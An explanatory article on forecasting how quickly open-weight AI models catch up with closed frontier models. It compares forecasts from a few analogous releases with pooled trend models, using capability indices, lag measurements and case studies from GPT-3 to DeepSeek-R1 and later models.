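# Forecasting the Spread of AI Capabilities: A Few Comparable Cases or a Pooled Trend

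## What is being forecast, and how is the delay measured?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability beyond the developer that first demonstrates it, to other developers and to models that anyone can download. For example, one company releases a model that writes better code or solves harder mathematics problems than any earlier model, and some time later a rival's model matches it. Forecasters try to predict how long it takes for a capability to become available from others, not how many people will use it.

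Most of this forecasting concerns the spread of capabilities from closed to open-weight language models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers its developer sets by training it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Examples include Meta's Llama models and many models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer's own service, or not at all. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. As Time explained in November 2024, the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires a developer to share the training data and code, which Meta does not do for Llama.

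The delay matters because publishing the weights is irreversible. A company that serves a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI therefore describes the delay as preparation time. While only closed models have a given hacking skill, defenders with access to those models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same skill without the safeguards. The delay also matters to regulators. Elizabeth Seger of the British think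 tank Demos told Time that a widening gap would leave the dangerous capabilities with closed models, which are easier to regulate, while a narrowing gap would force much harder decisions about open models.

One way to forecast the delay is to reason from analogues, meaning similar earlier releases. When a company releases a model with a striking new skill, the forecaster picks perhaps two or three analogues, finds out how long open-weight models took to match each one, and adjusts for whatever seems different this time. The forecast then depends heavily on which analogues the forecaster picked.

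The alternative is a pooled trend model, a regression or average fitted to many releases. The forecaster gathers every release that meets some rule, fits a line through their scores or delays over time, and extends the line to get the forecast. No single release affects the forecast much, and the forecaster doesn't have to judge which past case is most like the present one, but does have to assume that one process produced all the releases.

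Both methods start from past delays, and measuring a past delay takes more decisions than one might expect.

### Benchmarks, the frontier and capability indices

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standardized tests made up of tasks such as general-knowledge questions and mathematics or programming problems. The frontier is the best score that any released model of a given kind has reached by a given date. Closed and open-weight models therefore have separate frontiers, and each rises in steps as new models come out.

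A single benchmark does not last long enough to track these steps over several years. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes: the best models get nearly everything right, and the test no longer separates them. Hence the capability index, one number for a model's overall ability, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. In the version that CAISI (2026) applied to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, model *i* has a capability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

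p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, and because the difficulties are part of the fit, two models can share a scale without having taken all the same tests.

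The points on such a scale are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful. On CAISI's scale, 200 points correspond to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes its own index, with GPT-5 set at 150 by convention. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a Progress Index, also based on item response theory, for comparing models released years apart.

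### Months behind and points behind

The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a level and the first open-weight model to reach it. A web page that tracks the matter, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), writes it as a subtraction. For an open-weight model released on date D with score S,

gap = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

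One can also compare the two frontiers in index points on a given day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best closed model on the Progress Index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. The gap in score was 31 points. The lag was 93 days, measured from when an earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached Kimi's level.

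These two figures refer to different closed models. Kimi had caught up with Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2 was still ahead. An open-weight model "three months behind" has matched the level closed models reached three months ago. The delay alone does not indicate how hard the remaining points will be to gain.

The two measures also move differently. When a company releases a better closed model, the gap in score jumps that day, while the lag grows by one day per day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag reached 93 days only because another 29 days passed. A lag quoted for release day is therefore a low point, whereas an average over every day of a period, such as the four months (or 8 points) that Epoch AI found for early 2026, also includes the higher values between releases.

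### Looking forward and looking back

A lag can be measured starting from either the closed model or the open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it. Defenders care about this lag because they want to know when people will be able to download a capability that is now available only through a company's service.

The backward-looking lag starts from an open-weight model and measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same level. Raschka calculates it for each major open-weight model by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. By this rule, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

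For today's models, only the backward-looking lag can be measured, because the data already include the date when a closed model first scored 337. A score of 368 is an open gap, meaning that a closed model has reached it but no open-weight model had matched it by 3 December 2026, so its forward-looking lag is still unknown.

The measured lag of open-weight models predicts the next delay only if their developers match the next advance as quickly as they matched the last. Without that assumption, a three-month lag does not imply that today's frontier will be downloadable in three months. AISI declined to make this assumption about its own results on cyber skills. Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

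### The two lags of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open-weight model, on 23 July 2024. Time, reporting on a study by Epoch AI, wrote that the model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka gives a lag of 71 days for the same model.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 497 days (a little over 16 months) before the release of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B.

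Both figures are right because one release can cross many capability levels at once. In Epoch AI's study, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to reach the original GPT-4's level, and it went beyond it. Meta's blog post *Introducing Llama 3.1* described the model's benchmark results as competitive with GPT-4o's. The release therefore closed a gap that was 16 months old at GPT-4's level and 71 days old at Llama's own level. The 16 months are GPT-4's forward-looking lag, the figure needed in March 2023 to predict when an open-weight model would match it. To judge in July 2024 how dated the best open-weight model was, a reader needed Llama 3.1 405B's backward-looking lag of 71 days.

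Surprisingly little capability separates the two starting points. The first GPT-4 scores 126 in the table behind Epoch AI's index, and the OpenAI model of 13 May 2024 scores 128 on Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* page. The closed frontier had hardly risen in fourteen months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI prioritized making GPT-4's immediate successors cheaper and faster, not smarter. When the frontier is that flat, a difference of two points in an open-weight model's score can change its backward-looking lag by a year. Two points is also well within measurement error, since Epoch AI's confidence interval for the first GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 134.

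Cloutier and colleagues measure the delay from a third starting point, the first closed model of each "era" of AI development. For the earliest era, they compare Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4.

### What a forecaster must fix first

Before applying any method, a forecaster has to settle:

- which capability the forecast is about;
- which test measures it;
- whose models count;
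- what counts as matching;
- when the clock starts and stops.

Each of these can change the answer by months.

The measured lag can differ by capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber skills, which are lags of about six and four months. The findings collected on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page show a shorter lag for general capability (four months) than for cyber (six to seven), though they date from different months of 2026 and concern different models. A lag measured for one capability is therefore weak evidence about another, and it is unsettled even which of these two has the longer lag.

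The choice of test can matter even more. By DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so developers had less opportunity to prepare for them. Even two independent indices can disagree about the same model. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses, Claude 3 Opus had reached a level by March 2024 that no open-weight model matched until DeepSeek V3 that December. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, must have scored below that level, so it was more than four months behind on this index, roughly twice Raschka's 71 days under the same backward-looking rule. Part of the difference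 may come from the data, since Raschka's chart begins in May 2024. If his list of closed models begins then too, the measured lag for a July 2024 release could not exceed about 80 days.

The delay also depends on whose models are compared. CAISI's eight-month figure is the gap between American and Chinese models, a comparison that overlaps with closed against open-weight but is not the same. Counting only American open-weight models makes a large difference in Raschka's data. On 3 December 2026 the leader among them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models are usually counted only if they have been released, but Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies increasingly hold systems considerably ahead of anything the public can use. They cite an OpenAI model with gold-medal mathematics skills that the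 company was still holding back months after it launched GPT-5. Including such unreleased models would lengthen every lag, by an amount that outsiders mostly cannot measure.

"Matching" needs a definition because every score comes with error. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. By that rule, the average lag in early 2026 was four months. When it instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag in the same data was six months.

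The delay can be measured from the end of training, the announcement or the public release. OpenAI published results for its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the choice between those dates changes any lag measured against o3 by 117 days. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, Llama 3.1 405B was nearly two years behind. The end date is also ambiguous, because a developer may offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, according to a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

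The right dates to use depend on the purpose of the measurement. For preparation time, as AISI uses the term, the delay should be measured from when defenders can first use the closed model to when the weights of a matching model are public. For studying how quickly rival laboratories can reproduce an advance, it makes more sense to start at the announcement, when the rivals learn that the advance is possible.

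## How does a forecast from a few comparable releases work?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model that its developer had trained to reason at length before answering. No open-weight model could match it. A forecaster who wanted to predict when one would could have worked from analogues in six steps:

1. Describe the target release: what the model can do, on which tests, and how its developer says it works. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. It credited reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results and does not need examples to imitate.
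2. List candidate analogues. These are earlier closed models that opened a clear lead, and in September 2024 the obvious ones were GPT-3 and GPT-4.
3. Rate how closely each candidate resembles the target in the things that delay imitators: the cost of computing power (usually shortened to "compute"), the scarcity of people with the right expertise, how much the developer has published, and how much a capable rival wants to copy the model and release the result.
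4. Look up each analogue's forward-looking lag, which was about 23 months for GPT-3 and 16 for GPT-4.
5. Combine the lags, giving more weight to the closer analogues, and adjust for whatever is different this time.
6. Give a range, and say how likely the true lag is to fall inside it.

The fifth step can be an explicit calculation. If analogue *i* has lag L<sub>i</sub> and weight w<sub>i</sub>, and the weights add up to 1, the estimate is

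L = a × exp(Σ w<sub>i</sub> ln L<sub>i</sub>),

where *a* is the adjustment. On a logarithmic scale, a lag of twice the estimate and a lag of half the estimate count as equally large errors. That suits a quantity that can run to several times its usual length but can't fall below zero. Suppose the forecaster gives GPT-4, the more recent case, three times the weight of GPT-3. The combined lag is then 17.5 months. A forecaster who also expects reasoning training to cost much less than building a new model from scratch might set *a* at one half, and forecast about nine months.

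DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. The adjustment in this example moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough. The weights and the factor of one half come from the forecaster's beliefs about what caused the two earlier lags, not from the lags themselves, so the method depends on how well somebody has studied those cases.

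### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

The fullest set of case studies covers GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Ben Cottier wrote them up in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* after about 500 hours of work in 2022, including interviews or emails with some 30 experts. He examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", roughly a model of similar design and purpose with similar or better capabilities. GPT-NeoX-20B was one of the two that did not.

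DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, 7 months after GPT-3. Outsiders could first download a model as good as GPT-3 after 23 months, when Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022.

Both numbers need care when used as analogues. The 7 months run to December 2020, when DeepMind finished Gopher, but it published nothing about the model until December 2021, so an outside observer would have counted 19 months. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who applied for them, perhaps hundreds to thousands of people by Cottier's estimate. Cottier counted the model as equal to GPT-3 because its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was about 2% worse, just inside his threshold. He later added that, given what people had learned since, OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. So 23 months is probably too short as a lag for an open-weight model.

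Compute was the main obstacle in these cases, and expertise came second. Cottier estimated that an average project to build a GPT-3-like model spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though his 90% interval ran from 3 to 81 times. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and OPT-175B's about $1.7 million. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, so part of the 23 months was time in which the price fell. Expertise could partly substitute for money. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, but that about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million.

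Secrecy about methods mattered much less, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings. The obstacle also depended on who was trying to catch up. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, the two companies had lacked the insight, until GPT-3 succeeded, that models like it would be so useful and that making them larger would bring such predictable gains. A forecaster who uses GPT-3 as a comparable case therefore has to decide whether the next imitator looks more like DeepMind in 2020 or Meta in 2022.

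Cottier estimated, from rough intuition, how much his broader claims depend on his having started from GPT-3. If his language-model cases did not generalise at all in the way he had assumed, his probabilities for those claims would change by 20 percentage points on average, enough to lower a 70% probability to 50%.

The lag was much shorter for image generators. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August, less than five months later, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a model with broadly similar abilities. Cottier again explained the lag by compute. Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth as much of it as GPT-3 and used chips about six times as efficient, which would make it about 36 times cheaper to train. This explanation fits his ranking of the obstacles, but he offered it after the outcome was known. A forecast for o1-preview based only on DALL-E 2 would have been very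 close, while one based only on GPT-3 would have been wrong by a factor of five.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

R1 faced a low barrier by Cottier's ranking, because DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had already trained, and added reasoning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this second stage cost $294,000, compared with about $6 million for V3. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a run on 512 chips that lasted less than twelve days in all.

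The amount of published detail is harder to rate. OpenAI had disclosed that it used reinforcement learning, but it hid the text of o1's reasoning from users, as *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) reported on the day of release. Rivals therefore could not collect that text and train a model to imitate it. A forecaster might reasonably have expected this to delay them by months.

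It turned out to matter little, because DeepSeek's method did not need examples of reasoning. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average for the group. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with this procedure alone, giving it no human-written reasoning to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

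In the other cases, too, published detail is a poor guide to how long a model takes to match. OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about GPT-4 or o1, yet GPT-3 took the longest to match. Similarity ratings are useful only if the forecaster knows what delayed developers, which can differ from case to case.

Sources disagree on whether R1 caught up with o1-preview in 4.3 months. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released the weights under a permissive licence. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds a lag of 4.3 months, because R1 was the first open-weight model to pass several scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. But on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and only an updated version, R1-0528, closed the gap in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months.

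### Three eras and the halving claim

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reject a single continuous trend. They argue that a line through several years of scores on one set of tests would mislead, because people design each benchmark to separate the models available at the time, and it then saturates.

They instead divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Agentic models carry out long tasks with software tools. Each era has its own benchmarks, from grade-school mathematics problems in the first to software engineering and web research in the third. Within an era, each model is scored on each benchmark relative to the best result, which counts as 100, and its composite score is the average of these relative scores.

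On this account, the same cycle repeats in every era. A leading laboratory pulls ahead with a research advance, then the others work out the key ideas, reproduce them and close the gap. The relevant past cases are the first closed models of each era, so the comparison is an analogue forecast with three cases.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Delay | Average time between frontier releases |
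|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

The first delay runs from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era and call the pattern "remarkably consistent".

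Three cases are enough to show that catching up was faster in the third era than in the first, because a fall from about 17 months to about 5 is hard to reverse by choosing different dates or models. But they can't establish a rate, because three delays give only two ratios between successive delays, here 0.51 and 0.56, and both change with the choice of models. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 took 6 months to overtake it. Using that pair raises the second ratio to 0.71. If the original R1 counts as a match for o1-preview, the delays become 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, a steep fall followed by a slight rise.

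The first delay is uncertain too. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, about ten points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so an open-weight model outside the comparison may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner. Llama 2, the first open-weight contender of the early era, also began 35.8 points behind, about three times R1's initial deficit. Some of the speed-up in the second era may only be due to the smaller starting gap.

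Other measurements do not show steady halving either. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown to roughly 8–10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones. The lag on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* fell from over nine months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reports a lag of about 7 months in 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with its four-month average for general capability. These lags are mostly backward-looking and averaged over many levels of ability, so they don't directly contradict a claim about the first model of each era, but they make it risky to extend that claim to the next release.

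The last column of the table divides each delay by the average time between frontier releases. Open-weight developers took 2.4 release intervals to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third, so by this measure they have not been getting closer. Everyone has been releasing models faster, which may explain why the delay in months has shrunk. Three cases are too few to tell whether this is the explanation or the lead has really narrowed, but the two possibilities imply different forecasts if the pace of frontier releases levels off.

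### The range that three lags support

A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of delay can still calculate a range. Take three lags: 23 months for GPT-3, 16 for GPT-4 (the time until Llama 3.1 405B matched it) and 4.3 for o1-preview. Assume that the next lag comes from the same process as these three, and that lags from this process follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 80% prediction interval, meaning a range built to contain the next lag four times out of five, is then

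exp(m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)).

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the average of the logarithms (2.46) and *s* is their standard deviation (0.88). The 1 under the square root accounts for how far the new case may fall from the average, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the average itself. The multiplier *t* is 1.89, compared with 1.28 for a very large sample, because three cases give a poor estimate of how widely lags vary.

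The central estimate is exp(2.46), or about 12 months. The term after the ± sign is 1.92, so dividing and multiplying the central estimate by exp(1.92), or about 6.8, gives an interval from about 2 months to about 80.

A range from two months to more than six years is of little use for planning. The forecast is also sensitive to the choice of cases. Leaving out one case moves the central estimate to between 8 and 19 months, depending on the case. If R1-0528 rather than R1 counts as the match for o1-preview, a lag of 8.5 months replaces one of 4.3, and the interval narrows to between 5 and 44 months. The range is still wide without the logarithmic scale. The same calculation on the plain lags gives a range from minus 6 to 35 months, and a negative lag makes no sense here.

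More cases of the same kind would narrow the interval only so much, because most of its width reflects real differences between the cases, which averaging does not remove. Ten lags with the same average and scatter would still give an interval from about 3 to 42 months, and even a forecaster who knew the distribution exactly would give one from 4 to 36 months.

To narrow the range, the forecaster has to know why the lags differed. Suppose a new capability needs only a cheap extra stage of training on top of models that several rivals already have. Then o1-preview is the relevant precedent, perhaps along with DALL-E 2, and a forecast of three to nine months is defensible. The forecaster can exclude the longer lags of GPT-3 and GPT-4 because the conditions that produced them are absent. But the narrower range depends on a causal claim, and one or two cases are too few to test it. If the claim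 is wrong, the justified range is still 2 to 80 months.

Close study of a case also leaves uncertainty. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3's capabilities and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken six months to discover one or the other, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. That interval is much narrower than the statistical range, but the estimate took months of research and concerned a single past case.

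### Facts that no dataset records

The best argument for using analogues is that a forecaster can act on information missing from a table of release dates and scores. For example, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute (letting a model spend more computation on a question before it answers) by mid-2024. So when OpenAI released o1-preview, there was already reason to expect several rivals to move quickly.

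Forecasters got better information that November, when DeepSeek put a preview called R1-lite-preview on its website. The newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* reported that it performed comparably to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. DeepSeek also said that it would release R1 as open source, but gave no date. A dataset of lags would still have counted o1-preview as an open gap, because nobody could download a matching model. But a forecaster who had read the news knew that a rival had largely solved the technical problem and intended to publish the weights. The main uncertainty was when DeepSeek would publish them, and it did so about two months later.

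An analogue forecaster can also notice when the conditions behind an old lag no longer hold, which makes the lag a poor guide. Rethink Priorities attributed the 23-month lag in the spread of GPT-3-like models to expensive training and unpublished weights. The study argued that if training became more affordable while models stayed closed, protecting algorithmic insights would matter more and spread would be harder to limit overall. Two years later, o1-preview came close to that situation.

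The same case studies can also support the opposite adjustment. Cottier also expected ever-larger amounts of compute to remain crucial to AI progress, even through major changes in how people build AI. A forecaster who gave more weight to that expectation in September 2024 would have predicted a long wait for an open-weight model comparable to o1. Researchers outside AI have run controlled tests of how well people forecast from analogies, but here the choice between the two readings depended on how much compute it takes to teach an existing model to reason, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

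## How does a pooled trend model work?

A pooled trend model needs a large set of past delays, but a forecaster using one in September 2024 would not have had to decide whether o1-preview was more like GPT-3 or DALL-E 2. Researchers collect these delays in two main ways. They can combine many benchmarks into one capability index and compare the closed and open-weight frontiers on it, or they can measure a separate delay for each score on each benchmark and pool those delays.

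### One scale from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)),

where:

- C<sub>m</sub> is the capability of the model;
- D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of the benchmark, which is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it;
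- α<sub>b</sub> is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how fast scores rise as capability increases;
- σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in CAISI's formula.

CAISI's formula applies to single tasks and has no slope. Epoch AI's applies to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, and its slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, so the slope is steep. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

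Two models can end up on the same scale even if they have scores on different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a reference model with a capability of 130 has scores on both. Model A has a score only on the easier benchmark, and model B has a score only on the harder one.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 20% | 130 (fixed) |
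| A | 90% | not tested | 138.1 |
| B | not tested | 40% | 139.8 |

The first step is to find the difficulties from the reference model's scores. Rearranging the formula gives D = C − ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where *p* is the score, so the difficulties are 116.1 and 143.9. The second step is to use them to find the other two models' capabilities, with C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α. Model B's score is less than half of model A's, but its capability comes out slightly higher because its test was much harder.

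This comparison depends entirely on the reference model. If that model had scored 25% on the harder benchmark instead of 20%, the benchmark's difficulty would be 141.0, and B would fall to 136.9, behind A. The real index depends less on any one model because many models link its benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three scores or fewer. It estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

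The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values.

A benchmark's slope determines how precisely its scores can estimate a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of that range, a score error of five percentage points shifts the capability estimate by about 2.5 points on WeirdML but only 1 point on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that the closed frontier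 has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the error equals about two months of progress on WeirdML and one month on ARC-AGI.

A single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though, the formula explained 81% of the variation between models on average. The general index also includes almost no benchmarks that test cyber skills, so a lag on that index is weak evidence of a lag in hacking. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

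### From scores to a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the index and its own release. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.0. The first closed model to reach that score was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

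DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scores 149.2. GPT-5 had passed that level on 7 August 2025, so V4 Pro was 260 days behind, or eight and a half months. CAISI also placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, using a different set of benchmarks and its own version of the formula.

But a difference of 1.8 points between two models released in the same week adds three and a half months to the lag. The closed frontier stood at about 150 from August to November 2025. The lag is measured from August for an open-weight model just below that plateau, and from November for one just above it. The index's 90% intervals for these two models overlap, so it can't reliably place them on either side.

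Epoch AI reduces this problem with a bootstrap, a way to estimate error by resampling the data. It randomly draws a new set of benchmark scores, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and refits the index to them. After repeating this many times, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the refitted versions. The four-month average for early 2026 uses this lenient matching rule.

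Epoch AI has published two averages on this index:

| Published | Period | Average lag | Average gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |

The three-month lag in the first analysis's headline is rounded. Epoch AI calculated the lag by measuring the time between the dates when the open and closed frontiers reached the same score, then averaging over all the scores both had reached. For each day in the period, the May 2026 analysis instead took the best open-weight model available and measured how far back one had to go to find a closed frontier that was not significantly better.

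Epoch AI says the newer gap is slightly larger. The evidence for an increase is weak, because the interval around the first average easily includes four months and the two calculations average over different things. The gap also varied widely over the period covered by the first average. Under the rules used for that average, GPT-4 kept its lead for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 came within a point of it in May 2024. Two months later Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, and the gap disappeared until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

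Converting the table's gap in points into months does not give the reported lag. At 14 points a year, the closed frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points, but the reported lag is four months. Most of the difference comes from the matching rule, which is lenient toward open-weight models when measuring the lag in months but not when measuring the gap in points. Under the stricter rule, which requires a higher estimated score, the lag was six months.

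Missing test results can also distort the lag. In October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek's updated R1 from May. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked too large because newer open-weight models lacked enough results to be scored. In the September 2026 data, two open-weight models that were already out by October 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, score about three points higher than the updated R1. Using those later scores, the lag on 30 October 2025 was six and a half months, compared with more than ten if the updated R1 had still been the best open-weight model.

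### Extending the line

Using the average lag as a forecast assumes that the next lag will be typical. A trend line can also account for the direction in which the scores are moving.

The September 2026 data contain eleven open-weight models that outscored every earlier open-weight model, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. A least-squares line through their scores rises by 10.4 points a year. Extending this line gives a forecast of when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and which scores 162.5. The line reaches that score in May 2027, so the forward-looking lag is 11 months.

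An open-weight model matched Claude Fable 5 much sooner, at least on another index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, five months after Fable 5's release. By Raschka's count, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level was Claude Fable 5.1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 when its weights came out.

Part of the error arises because the forecast starts from the fitted line instead of the latest score. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, but the line passes through 154.0 on that date. Starting from the line amounts to assuming that Kimi K3 was a lucky release and that the next ones will fall back to the trend. Starting from Kimi K3's own score with the same slope gives a lag of seven months. The line is fitted to only eleven releases, so leaving out Kimi K3 lowers the slope to 9.1 points a year and lengthens the forecast lag to 14 months.

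### A clock for every score

The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found R1 to be 4.3 months behind o1-preview does not use an index. It sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. Each threshold that both kinds of model have reached gives one datapoint, which is dated to the release of the open-weight model, so the lags are backward-looking.

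Suppose three closed models score 40%, 45% and 50% on a benchmark in March, June and September. In December an open-weight model scores 52%, and no earlier open-weight model had reached 40%. It passes all three closed models' scores at once, which gives lags of nine, six and three months. The average lag is six months, although the open-weight model is only three months behind the September model. This method can therefore give a longer lag than Raschka's release-day figures, even from the same scores.

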